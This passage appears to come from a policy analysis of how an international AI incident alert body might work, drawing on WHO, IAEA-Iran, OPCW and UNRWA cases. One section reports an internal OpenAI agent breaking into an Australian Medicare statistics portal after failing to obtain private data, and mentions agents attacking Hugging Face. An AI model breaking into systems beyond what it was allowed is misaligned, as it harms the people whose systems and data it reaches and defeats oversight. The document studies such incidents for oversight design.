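As a partial remedy, the panel proposed that WHO assume a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people unless evidence shows otherwise (Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*). Under that rule, China could not have reassured anyone by reporting that it had found no clear evidence of such spread, and withholding data would have kept the alert in place. An AI body could assume that an escaped agent is still active until the developer shows that it has stopped. This would produce more false alarms,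 but it would give the developer a reason to hand over its logs quickly.

### The revised health regulations

WHO's member states amended the regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The main change for alerts is a new category, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action. The amendments also create an implementation committee and financing arrangements, and require each state to name a national authority for the regulations.

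In January 2020, the experts had asked for an alert level below a PHEIC. Negotiators considered one, an "early action alert", but instead added a level above a PHEIC. If the events of 23 January happened again, a divided committee would still have only two choices, to declare a PHEIC or not. The amendments also did not give WHO the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice, which the Independent Panel had recommended.

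Under the regulations, amendments bind every state that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected these on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the text was vague, would widen WHO's influence over domestic policy and did too little to protect the organization from Chinese political influence. Tedros replied that the amendments respected national sovereignty. He was right that WHO's advice remained non-binding, but the American complaint about China had some merit, because the amendments would not have made Beijing release the missing data any sooner.

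The United States, which had complained most about a late alert, stayed outside the revised system and left WHO six months later. A director-general who declares a "pandemic emergency" will be using a category that the United States has refused to accept.

### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, had been researching medical spending and had failed to get private data from a health agency. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used documents that the Australian government had tabled in parliament.

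Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare break-in when it happened. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched billions of past runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the break-in. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the subject did not come up (Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia).

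OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

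Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

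If an alert body had existed, its rules would have determined when other governments heard about the break-in. The table uses Australian dates and assumes that OpenAI and the Australian government would otherwise have acted as they did.

| Rule | Alert | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must scan agents' logs continuously and report break-ins within a day | 20 June | 1 |
| Developers must report a break-in within a day of identifying it | 13 August at the latest | 55 |
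| The victim's government must confirm the incident first | 15 September | 88 |
| The victim's government must agree to publication | 24 September | 97 |
| The developer's government must agree | Unknown, perhaps never | – |
| The head of the body must judge it an international emergency | Probably never | – |

### Fixed triggers or judgement

The first two rules use a fixed trigger, an AI agent entering a computer system without permission. A rival government can check whether this happened without trusting anyone's opinion of how serious it was, and the secretariat cannot quietly delay the alert. The 20 June date is optimistic because it depends on software recognising the break-in among an enormous number of harmless actions. But OpenAI later found signs of the break-in in its logs, so they were evidently there in June.

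A deadline that starts when a company identifies an incident rewards companies for investigating slowly. The rule could instead start the clock at the first suspicion, and require a company that has had one break-in to search for others within, say, two weeks. OpenAI identified its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a two-week search would have ended on 3 August, nine days before the Medicare incident appeared in its records. Companies could still argue over definitions. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, used the mild term "security vulnerability" for what its agent had done.

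Fixed triggers would also produce many alerts about small incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers reported 300 break-ins a year and three were real emergencies. If the body alerted the world to all 300, governments would soon stop reading the alerts. If its head chose which ones to declare emergencies, catching 90% of the real ones and wrongly declaring 5% of the others, the body would still issue about 18 declarations a year, about 15 of them false. It therefore makes sense to use fixed triggers for routine notices and judgement for rare emergencies, and to require stronger evidence for declaring an emergency than for issuing a notice.

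### One level or several

A notice could give governments the signs of the intrusion and ask them to check their own systems. A notice about the Medicare intrusion could have gone out on 13 August, six weeks before Albanese's announcement, without anyone claiming that a hacked statistics portal was an international emergency. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents acted together, would have been a better candidate for a higher alert level.

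Having several alert levels can also break a deadlock. Suppose that on 22 January 2020 fifteen experts had put the chance of a global epidemic at anything from 20% to 60%, and a PHEIC was worth declaring above 40%. They would have split over whether to declare one. But if cheaper steps, such as ordering tests and preparing hospitals, were worth taking above 10%, all fifteen could have supported a lower alert that day.

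With a middle alert level, though, an official under pressure from Washington or Beijing could issue a moderate warning when the evidence justified a severe one, and would look less negligent than if they had issued nothing. WHO had six phases for pandemic influenza in 2009 and still hesitated before declaring the sixth. One safeguard is to make the middle level expire after seven days unless the secretariat raises it or publishes reasons for renewing it. There should also be few levels, because governments may not believe fine distinctions between them.

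### Publishing disagreement

In January 2020 WHO told governments that its emergency committee had "divergent views", but it explained only why some members thought an alert premature, not why the other half wanted one. An unusually exposed government, perhaps one with many flights from Wuhan, might have acted on the reasons for an alert. In July 2022, when nine of fifteen experts opposed declaring a PHEIC for mpox, WHO published the arguments on both sides and Tedros declared one anyway.

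The Medicare notice has a fixed trigger and needs no vote, so publishing the arguments would not have made it come sooner. Publishing them would matter when experts decide whether to raise the alert level. Naming the dissenters would let outsiders check whether experts divided along national lines, but it could expose an expert to punishment at home. Publishing the reasons and the vote count without names would protect experts better, though in a committee of fifteen the names may still leak.

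### Acting without the affected state's consent

An AI incident usually affects at least two states in different ways, because one has the victim and the other has the developer. Australia was a friendly government with good reason to complain, yet the tabled documents show its officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had a good reason to want time, because an alert that identifies an unrepaired weakness can invite other attackers. They may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, and a rule requiring their consent would have let them delay an alert for either reason.

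A short deadline would give the victim some time for repairs without letting it block the alert. The developer would tell the secretariat and the victim at the same time, and the secretariat would notify the other governments five days later, whether or not the victim had finished its repairs. Services Australia took five days from OpenAI's email to confirm the weakness. With a report on 13 August, the notice would have gone out on 18 August, 37 days before the public learned of the breach. The notice could have omitted the portal's name. Each government would also need a contact point staffed at all hours, as the health regulations require, so that warnings don't sit unread in a public inbox.

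The developer's government is harder to overrule. It may have no repairs to make and a national company to protect, and it can cut off access to the laboratories if the secretariat publishes against its wishes. WHO faced this trade-off with China in January 2020. A law requiring companies to report directly to the secretariat would reduce its dependence on the government's goodwill, but that government would have to pass and enforce the law. At the least, founders could give the government a day to correct factual errors and the right to attach a reply, with the alert going out at the end of that day regardless.

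## Answering an accusation of bias

A government that is allowed to attach a reply to an alert will often use it to accuse the secretariat of bias. "Bias" can mean several different complaints, and answering one does not answer the others. If a government complains about a vote and the secretariat defends its laboratory work, suspicious readers will notice that it has not addressed the complaint.

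Iran's dispute with the IAEA is the most useful current case because Iran has made almost every kind of accusation and has shut inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites.

### Five kinds of charge

| The charge is against | What the accuser would need to show | An answer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The facts reported | A sample, document or inference was wrong | Describe the test and let others repeat it |
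| The choice of what to report | Similar cases elsewhere got less attention | Publish the rule for choosing cases, or name whoever ordered the report |
| The head's conduct | The head said or did something that served one side | Correct the statement, or hand the case to a deputy |
| The governing body's vote | Members treated like cases differently | Leave the member states to defend their own votes |
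| The use others make of a report | A government stretched the findings or acted on them for its own ends | Contradict that government by name |

The weight a charge of bias deserves also depends on who makes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other governments think a body is 20% likely to be biased. A state the body has accused has a reason to complain even if the body is fair, so it might complain 95% of the time if the body is biased and 80% of the time if it is fair. Its complaint should raise the other governments' estimate only to about 23%. A state that usually supports the body might complain 50% of the time if the body is biased and 5% if it is fair, so its complaint should raise the estimate to about 71%. The body's own staff are in a similar position to the supportive state, so their dissent can do more damage than a foreign ministry's protest.

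### The IAEA and Iran since May 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later stopped keeping to it. Separately, the IAEA began asking Iran in 2019 to explain uranium particles found at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites.

In November 2024 the Board of Governors asked the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of these questions by spring 2025 (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Grossi delivered it on 31 May, concluding that Iran had hidden nuclear material and work at three sites that were part of an organised programme, which ran until the early 2000s. He also wrote that the agency had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

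The later dates come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (19–3–11) |
| 13 June | Israel begins bombing Iran, including nuclear sites. The United States joins on 22 June, and the attacks end on 24 June |
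| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister sign an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections |
| 20 November | The Board demands information on Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the agency stops its inspections |
| 10 June | The Board repeats its finding (21–3–10) |
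| 9 September | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council (23–3–8) |

The agency had decided by the end of June 2025, before Iran's president signed the suspension law, to withdraw its inspectors for safety reasons. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran justified the law by citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

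The Cairo agreement set out procedures for all of Iran's declared facilities, whereas inspectors had previously returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. By 19 November 2025 they had inspected many of the sites that the bombing had missed, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had still not sent the required report on the bombed sites and the material in them. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, attributed Iran's cancellation of the agreement to the Board's vote on 20 November.

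Iran told the agency on 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued. The second round of attacks that month killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that the IAEA would get no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*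 (2026).

### Iran's charges against the agency's report

Iran answered the May report within three days. The IAEA sent the answer to every member state as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a decent practice that lets other governments read the accusation in full.

Iran argued that the assessment of the undeclared sites came entirely from documents and claims supplied by Israel, an enemy that had killed Iranian scientists. It said that one site had been a plant for extracting sodium sulphate, that another had been a warehouse district, and that saboteurs had probably planted the uranium. It also said that the Board had closed the whole subject in 2015.

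The public record contradicts parts of this accusation. In alleging sabotage, Iran accepts that the uranium particles were there, so the case cannot rest on Israeli documents alone. The particles were also discovered after the Board had closed its earlier inquiry, and new evidence is a fair reason to reopen a question. The sabotage theory is harder to judge because outsiders have neither the samples nor the intelligence files. The agency found Iran's explanations not technically credible, while Iran promised supporting documents "in due course".

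Iran also complained that it had never had a chance to answer several of the claims. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), which supported censuring Iran, listed several findings as new. That shows they were new to the public, but not whether Iran had seen them. A secretariat can avoid this dispute by sending its draft findings to the accused state and recording the date.

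Iran objected that nine of the report's 22 pages dealt with four old sites when the Board had named only two. It also objected to the discussion of 60% enrichment, correctly noting that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not forbid it. But the Board had largely decided the scope and timing by asking about all "past and present outstanding issues" and setting the deadline, and Grossi's best reply was to point to that instruction.

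Iran also accused Grossi of exaggerating the issues in interviews. A long-serving member of the agency's safeguards staff, writing in Soldier of the Pen's *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), called Iran's accusations against the department unjustified but partly accepted the criticism of Grossi's public remarks. That concession deserves more weight than Iran's complaint because it came from an insider.

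During the June strikes, Grossi told CNN that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that this came too late and that Grossi had obscured it in his report. That accusation is wrong, because the report did include the point, but the point was easy to miss and the Board left it out of its resolution. An alert's first paragraph should state what the secretariat has not found, so that a government quoting the alert would have to cut it deliberately.

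Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General gave critics another argument, though no one has identified a report that his candidacy changed. Iran's conduct suggests that it still found him useful. He advised on verification at the indirect US-Iran talks in Geneva in February 2026, less than two weeks after Iran had refused his inspectors access to Isfahan.

### The vote and the strikes

Iran's most serious charge is that the June 2025 resolution opened the way to war. The bombing began the next day, and Baghaei called the resolution a pretext for it. But the resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), did not authorise force. In it, the Board supported a diplomatic solution, including the talks between Washington and Tehran, and postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council.

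UN Geneva (2025) mentioned an impending Israeli attack in its account of the vote, so the threat was already public. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterwards that he had ordered the operation the previous November. The record therefore contradicts the claim that the vote caused the attack, but does not show whether the vote affected the date or made the attack easier to defend abroad.

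The same problem arose in 2026. On 27 February the agency sent its members a confidential report that pointed to Isfahan, where Iran had stored near-bomb-grade uranium. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) noted that Washington could use the report to support its case, as it could earlier ones. The attack came the next day. American forces had already gathered in the region, so the report did not start the preparations, but a government looking for justification could cite it.

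Baghaei has also claimed that any non-compliance results from the attacks. That is wrong about the original finding, which predates the war and concerns the unexplained uranium, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. He has a better case on the later dispute over access, which would not exist in its present form if nobody had bombed the sites.

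The charge that the agency failed to condemn the strikes is true in a narrow sense. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's Grossi 'deeply concerned' after Israel attack on Iran nuclear facilities* quotes Grossi as telling the Board on 13 June 2025 that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked". He also reminded the Board that, under resolutions by the agency's full membership, an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter. His later reports named Israel and the United States as the attackers. He left readers to connect these statements, and he does not appear to have condemned either government. After the second attack he expressed "concern" and focused on the radiation risk, according to the IAEA (2026).

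The accusation of bias is stronger against the Board. In a June 2026 resolution, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board regretted at length that Iran had let nobody verify its uranium for a year, but did not mention the bombing. In March 2022 it had deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and seizure of nuclear sites there. The cases differ, because Russia occupied a working power plant and stayed. Still, bombing plants that the agency inspects attacks its work at least as directly, and a Board applying one rule to every state would have mentioned it.

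European governments have answered mainly on legal grounds. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States called the agency's work professional, independent and impartial. They argued that no state may suspend safeguards under any circumstances, and that the Board had waited more than a year before reporting Iran. They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that no technical or safety reason now prevented inspections. The EU also said that no technical reason prevented them, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

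This is a good answer to the claim that inspections are impossible, but it does not answer Iran's fear that somebody will bomb the sites again. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, had called safe access "materially impossible" because of the strikes. In November, Najafi argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

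Iran's case has not persuaded the rest of the Board. Between June and September 2026, two states moved from abstaining to voting against Iran, while Russia and China continued to support it. These votes measure opinion of Iran's refusals more than trust in the agency, but they give no sign that more states were coming to see the agency as biased.

### The leaked data

Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, an opinionated post, repeats the charge without citing proof. No public evidence seems to confirm it, and the agency could hardly prove that no employee had ever passed anything on.

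A weaker version of the charge is well supported. Confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists, as the Associated Press story *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (PBS, 2026) shows. The United States, one of the governments that bombed Iran, also receives them legitimately as a member of the Board.

Gharibabadi suspects that the agency wants to inspect the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons worked. There is no evidence of that motive, but a detailed report on the damage at an underground enrichment plant would provide that information. The agency could offer to tell the Board only how much uranium it had verified, and keep descriptions of the damage at its Vienna headquarters.

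In May 2025 the agency made its own accusation, saying it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its confidential documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. This does not clear the agency of Iran's charge, but it does suggest that its security was weak enough for a determined government to obtain its secrets.

### Dissent inside the OPCW over Douma

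In the Iranian case the accusations came from outside. The OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, had to answer its own former inspectors.

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and launched missiles at Syrian targets a week later, before the OPCW's fact-finding team had reached the site. The team's task was to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not to identify who had. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used one, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

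Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked. Its author, Ian Henderson, thought the two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That autumn WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that an early draft of the team's report misrepresented the evidence. Russia, Syria's ally, had said from the start that the attack was staged, and now had support from inside the organisation. Henderson addressed an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020.

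The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 the investigators found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Arias said one had played only a minor supporting role and the other had left before most of the analysis. He said they were not whistle-blowers and that he stood by the report.

Outside critics had asked whether the cylinders had fallen from the air and why the published report left out the contrary view, but the inquiry addressed a different charge, which none of them had made. Arias's remarks about the two men's roles gave readers a reason to discount their views, but did not identify an error in Henderson's calculation.

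The OPCW's separate team for identifying perpetrators gave a fuller answer in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified. It also examined the theory that the attack was staged and found that the evidence did not support it. Russia and Syria rejected the finding.

The record supports the complaint that the OPCW kept serious dissent out of its published report, but it contradicts the claim that the attack was staged. It is less clear whether managers shut out the dissenters for political reasons or because they thought them wrong. If the OPCW had published the engineer's view in March 2019 with a rebuttal beside it, Russia would still have quoted it, but other governments would have had the rebuttal the same day instead of nearly four years later.

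### Showing methods and agreeing procedures

The clearest evidence that a response to an accusation restored access comes from an earlier dispute with Iran. Saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, and Iranian officials suggested that the agency's cameras there had helped them. In November, Grossi complained that Iran had broken a September agreement to let the agency back in, according to The Jerusalem Post. In December the agency let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera, and Iran allowed it to install new ones.

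The agency regained its equipment for about six months but did not see the recordings, which Iran kept. Iran removed cameras the following June after the Board criticised it. Still, the agency could test the complaint, and showing how the device worked was enough to overcome it.

The Cairo agreement had a similar history. Grossi spent the summer of 2025 asking about Iran's concerns, and the new procedures took account of them while staying within the existing safeguards agreement. Inspectors then reached many more sites than before. The Cairo agreement lasted 72 days. Iran had not fully kept it, and the Board might reasonably have lost patience, but its vote gave Iran an occasion to end the agreement.

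In both cases the secretariat made a practical bargain that ended after the governing body voted. An AI alert body could ask its members to wait a fixed period, say 90 days, before voting on a state that was meeting the terms of such a bargain. A state could exploit the delay by cooperating just enough to postpone every vote, so the waiting period should end at once if the state missed an agreed step.

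Publishing methods has worked less well with governments that had already committed themselves to a position. In 2003 the agency publicly described its tests in Iraq, but this did not stop the invasion. The 2023 finding on Douma did not change Russia's position. Publishing methods is more likely to help with governments that have no fixed position, though their beliefs are hard to observe.

### Asking outsiders to review the work

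An outside review has at least restored funding. In January 2024 Israel accused twelve employees of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. UNRWA quickly dismissed most of them, but more than a dozen donors suspended payments. A review led by former French foreign minister Catherine Colonna reported in April that UNRWA had more thorough neutrality rules than similar organisations but still had breaches to deal with. Germany resumed cooperation two days later.

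Canada and Sweden had resumed funding UNRWA before the review appeared, so it cannot explain every donor's return. The review gave governments that already wanted to support UNRWA a reason they could defend at home. It did not convince Israel, whose parliament voted that October to ban UNRWA from operating on Israeli territory. Similarly, WHO's independent review after COVID-19 did not keep the United States as a member.

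A review is most useful for charges that outsiders can investigate. Reviewers could read the confidential files and check whether the IAEA's analysts had given Iran a chance to respond to each claim, but they could not determine whether the Board should have voted as it did. An accused state should help choose the reviewers, because it will otherwise call them biased too. If it helped choose them, it would find the result harder to dismiss, though a determined government could still do so.

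### Condemning attacks on the body's work

Iran now presents condemnation of the strikes as a condition for access. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November 2026 that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Condemnation alone is unlikely to be enough, because other Iranian officials have asked for a definitive end to the war, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that verification must be part of a diplomatic deal.

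The one close precedent is Israel's June 1981 bombing of a reactor near Baghdad that the agency safeguarded. Both the Board and the Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites, but it also built a secret programme that they missed until 1991. The condemnation may have helped to preserve formal access, but it did not stop Iraq from hiding the programme.

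When the agency's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in 1982, the United States walked out and suspended its participation for several months. Savage Minds reports Iran's claim, based on declassified documents, that Washington had threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension.

A secretariat could make itself less open to accusations of bias by agreeing the wording of its statements beforehand. Its founders could require the head to issue the same statement within a day of any attack on a site under its inspection, naming the attacker if known, so that the head would not have to defend a decision about whether to speak or what to say. For an AI body, the rule could cover anyone who bombs or sabotages a data centre after an alert has identified it. The United States and China might both accept this in advance, since neither would know whose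 data centre would be attacked first. If one of them later carried out an attack, it would still be angry about the statement, but it would already have agreed to the rule.

### Changing people, or saying nothing

Replacing the accused officials seldom works by itself. After UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999, Iraq still did not admit weapons inspectors until late 2002, when it faced an invasion. Donors suspended UNRWA's funding even though it had dismissed accused staff.

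Iran can already refuse individual inspectors under its safeguards agreement, and has done so. It told the agency in 2025 that the refusals affected only a few people and that it would accept replacements. This right lets an accused state act on its suspicion of a particular inspector without ending inspections, but it also lets the state remove the people who know its programme best. An AI body could allow each government a few refusals a year, as long as it never had to replace someone in the middle of a case.

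Replacing a head would be more dangerous because, as the tribunal reasoned in Bustani's case, it would expose later heads to pressure. A head who has made a real mistake can correct it publicly instead.

A secretariat does well to stay silent when an accusation contains nothing to check. When the IAEA was about to vote in September 2026, Iran's mission called its reporting "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The statement contained no specific claim for the agency to rebut. If an allegation is specific, such as that a named official passed a named file to a foreign government, the secretariat should at least say who is investigating and when they will report, even if secrecy prevents it from publishing all the findings.

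## Testing whether states trust and act on the alerts

A government can easily praise an alert body or accuse it of bias without meaning it. To find out whether the body works, its founders would need evidence that is harder to fake. They can record what governments say about the body, what citizens tell pollsters, and what governments do after an alert. None of these is a direct measure of trust, and the results can conflict.

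### Words, polls and actions

On 31 January 2020, the day after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, the United States announced limits on travellers from China. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the states that gave WHO's declaration, or its later use of the word "pandemic", as a reason for restricting their borders. In early March, 77% of Americans said they trusted WHO to manage the response to international outbreaks, and they ranked it above the military, non-profits and governments, according to LSE's *Why public trust in the WHO matters* (2020). By May, President Trump had suspended American payments to WHO and accused it of favouring China.

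Judging by its actions and statements, the American government believed WHO's alert but considered WHO biased. It could have held both views, because a government can believe a warning and still think it came late and with bad advice.

Actions are the best evidence of the three because governments must give something up to act. But an action shows only that a government thought the alert likely enough to be true to justify acting, and governments set that threshold differently. One government might think an alert 60% likely to be true and do nothing, while another thinks it 25% likely and acts. An observer who counted actions would wrongly conclude that the second government trusted the body more.

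Officials in the same government can also disagree. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes a meeting in Oman on 3 February 2020. Seif Al-Abri, who ran disease surveillance at the health ministry, told a government committee that WHO advised against travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China. A survey of health officials might have shown trust in WHO's advice that a count of flight suspensions would have missed.

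### What governments did after the Ebola alert

WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August 2014. It advised the affected countries to screen departing travellers, and advised all countries against general bans on travel or trade. The International Health Regulations require governments that impose stricter measures to justify them to WHO.

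Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked what governments had done by searching official, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, and writing to embassies when those were unclear. They found usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the regulations. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another 15 imposed other serious restrictions, mostly quarantine or a medical certificate, though a certificate proves little when symptoms can take three weeks to appear. In total, 58 of the 187 states (31%) exceeded or disregarded WHO’s advice.

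The search took place seven months after the alert, when Ebola was declining and some governments had relaxed their rules, so the figure may understate the peak. The figure also covers only announced rules, not how border officers applied them.

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) found that 44 of 194 states imposed barriers, and dated each decision, so we can examine whether the alert prompted them. Only two, Gambia and Bahrain, had imposed barriers before the alert on 8 August. Almost half of the 44, about 20 states, did so in the next two weeks, compared with about 24 in the other 290 days studied.

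The course of the outbreak does not explain this timing very well. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called the epidemic unprecedented on 31 March, more than four months before the declaration. States stopped adding barriers about 90 days after the declaration, although cases were still rising. In Worsnop's statistical model, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, holding the number of cases constant. The difference remained when she controlled for media coverage.

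Rich countries were no more likely than poor ones to impose barriers in those two weeks, which is evidence against the possibility that powerful governments became frightened in early August, pressed WHO to declare an emergency and closed their own borders. Of the characteristics tested, only location in Africa made a difference. A smaller wave of barriers followed in October, after the first infection inside the United States, so WHO's alert was not the only trigger. The study relies on the timing of one outbreak and does not show whether the alert worked by frightening officials, voters or both.

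### What governments did after the COVID-19 alert

WHO gave similar advice when it declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, and this time every state bound by the regulations had disregarded it by the end of March. Worsnop and her colleagues recorded when each state first imposed a restriction that went against the advice, such as an entry ban, a flight suspension or a quarantine. Only 27 states, or 14%, had done so before the declaration. First restrictions peaked in the days after the declaration and again in the days after 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

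The researchers allowed for new cases, press coverage and events such as the closure of Wuhan. Their result is more convincing for January than for March, because Europe became the centre of the pandemic within two days of WHO's March announcement. Think Global Health's *Tracking Coronavirus in Countries With and Without Travel Bans* is also consistent with the January result. It covered 96 countries and territories with travel restrictions in April 2020, and the restrictions most often began on 31 January.

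*The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 11,431 measures and found that over 60% of WHO's members had adopted at least one before the declaration. This figure is higher than the 14% because it includes health screening and travel warnings, which WHO does not regard as serious interference with travel. Any study of how many states acted on an alert therefore has to define acting beforehand, since the answer could be 14% or 60% for the same states on the same day.

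### Ignoring the warning or only the advice

The rush of border restrictions after WHO's alarm suggests that many governments accepted the warning but rejected the advice that came with it. A government that thought the alarm worthless would have had no reason to close its border the next day. These restrictions undermine the common claim that states ignored WHO in 2020, though they do not show that every state believed it.

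Some states may have acted on an alert because their voters believed it. In 2009, 47 states imposed barriers during the H1N1 influenza pandemic against WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments did this to avoid losing support at home. If so, an alert can change a government's policy even when its ministers' opinion of the disease stays the same.

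A warning is also easier to accept than advice. WHO's warning concerned each state's own safety, but its advice was to keep borders open, partly so that other states would not hide future outbreaks for fear of travel bans. Everyone would share that benefit, possibly years later, while each government alone would be blamed for a case imported into its country. Canada championed the 2005 revision of the health regulations and then restricted visas during the Ebola outbreak, according to *Canada's Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak* (2016). Its earlier support makes hostility to WHO an unlikely motive.

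Distrust may still have played a part. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued that the travel rules were one side of a bargain. It said the affected countries and WHO had failed to do their part before and during the outbreak, and that other governments would not accept criticism from them. This distrust concerned competence, because these governments doubted that anyone was containing the disease.

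The advice may also have been wrong for COVID-19. According to *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, complete closures temporarily slowed the virus and targeted closures did less. The targeted closures in place by 5 February were not enough to slow the pandemic. WHO conceded on 11 February that short restrictions might make sense early in an outbreak. A government that rejected the advice may simply have judged the evidence differently.

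An alert body can distinguish whether a government believes a warning from whether it accepts the advice by recording responses to each separately. It could also suggest several responses, some more burdensome than others. Suppose an AI alert suggests that governments search their own networks for the escaped agents, block the model's traffic, and suspend related models at home. If a government would find these steps worthwhile when the probability that the alert is true exceeds 1%, 10% and 40% respectively, and it takes only the first two, it probably thinks the alert is between 10% and 40% likely to be true. Outsiders would have to estimate the thresholds, but even a rough range is more informative than knowing only whether the government acted.

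### What surveys have measured

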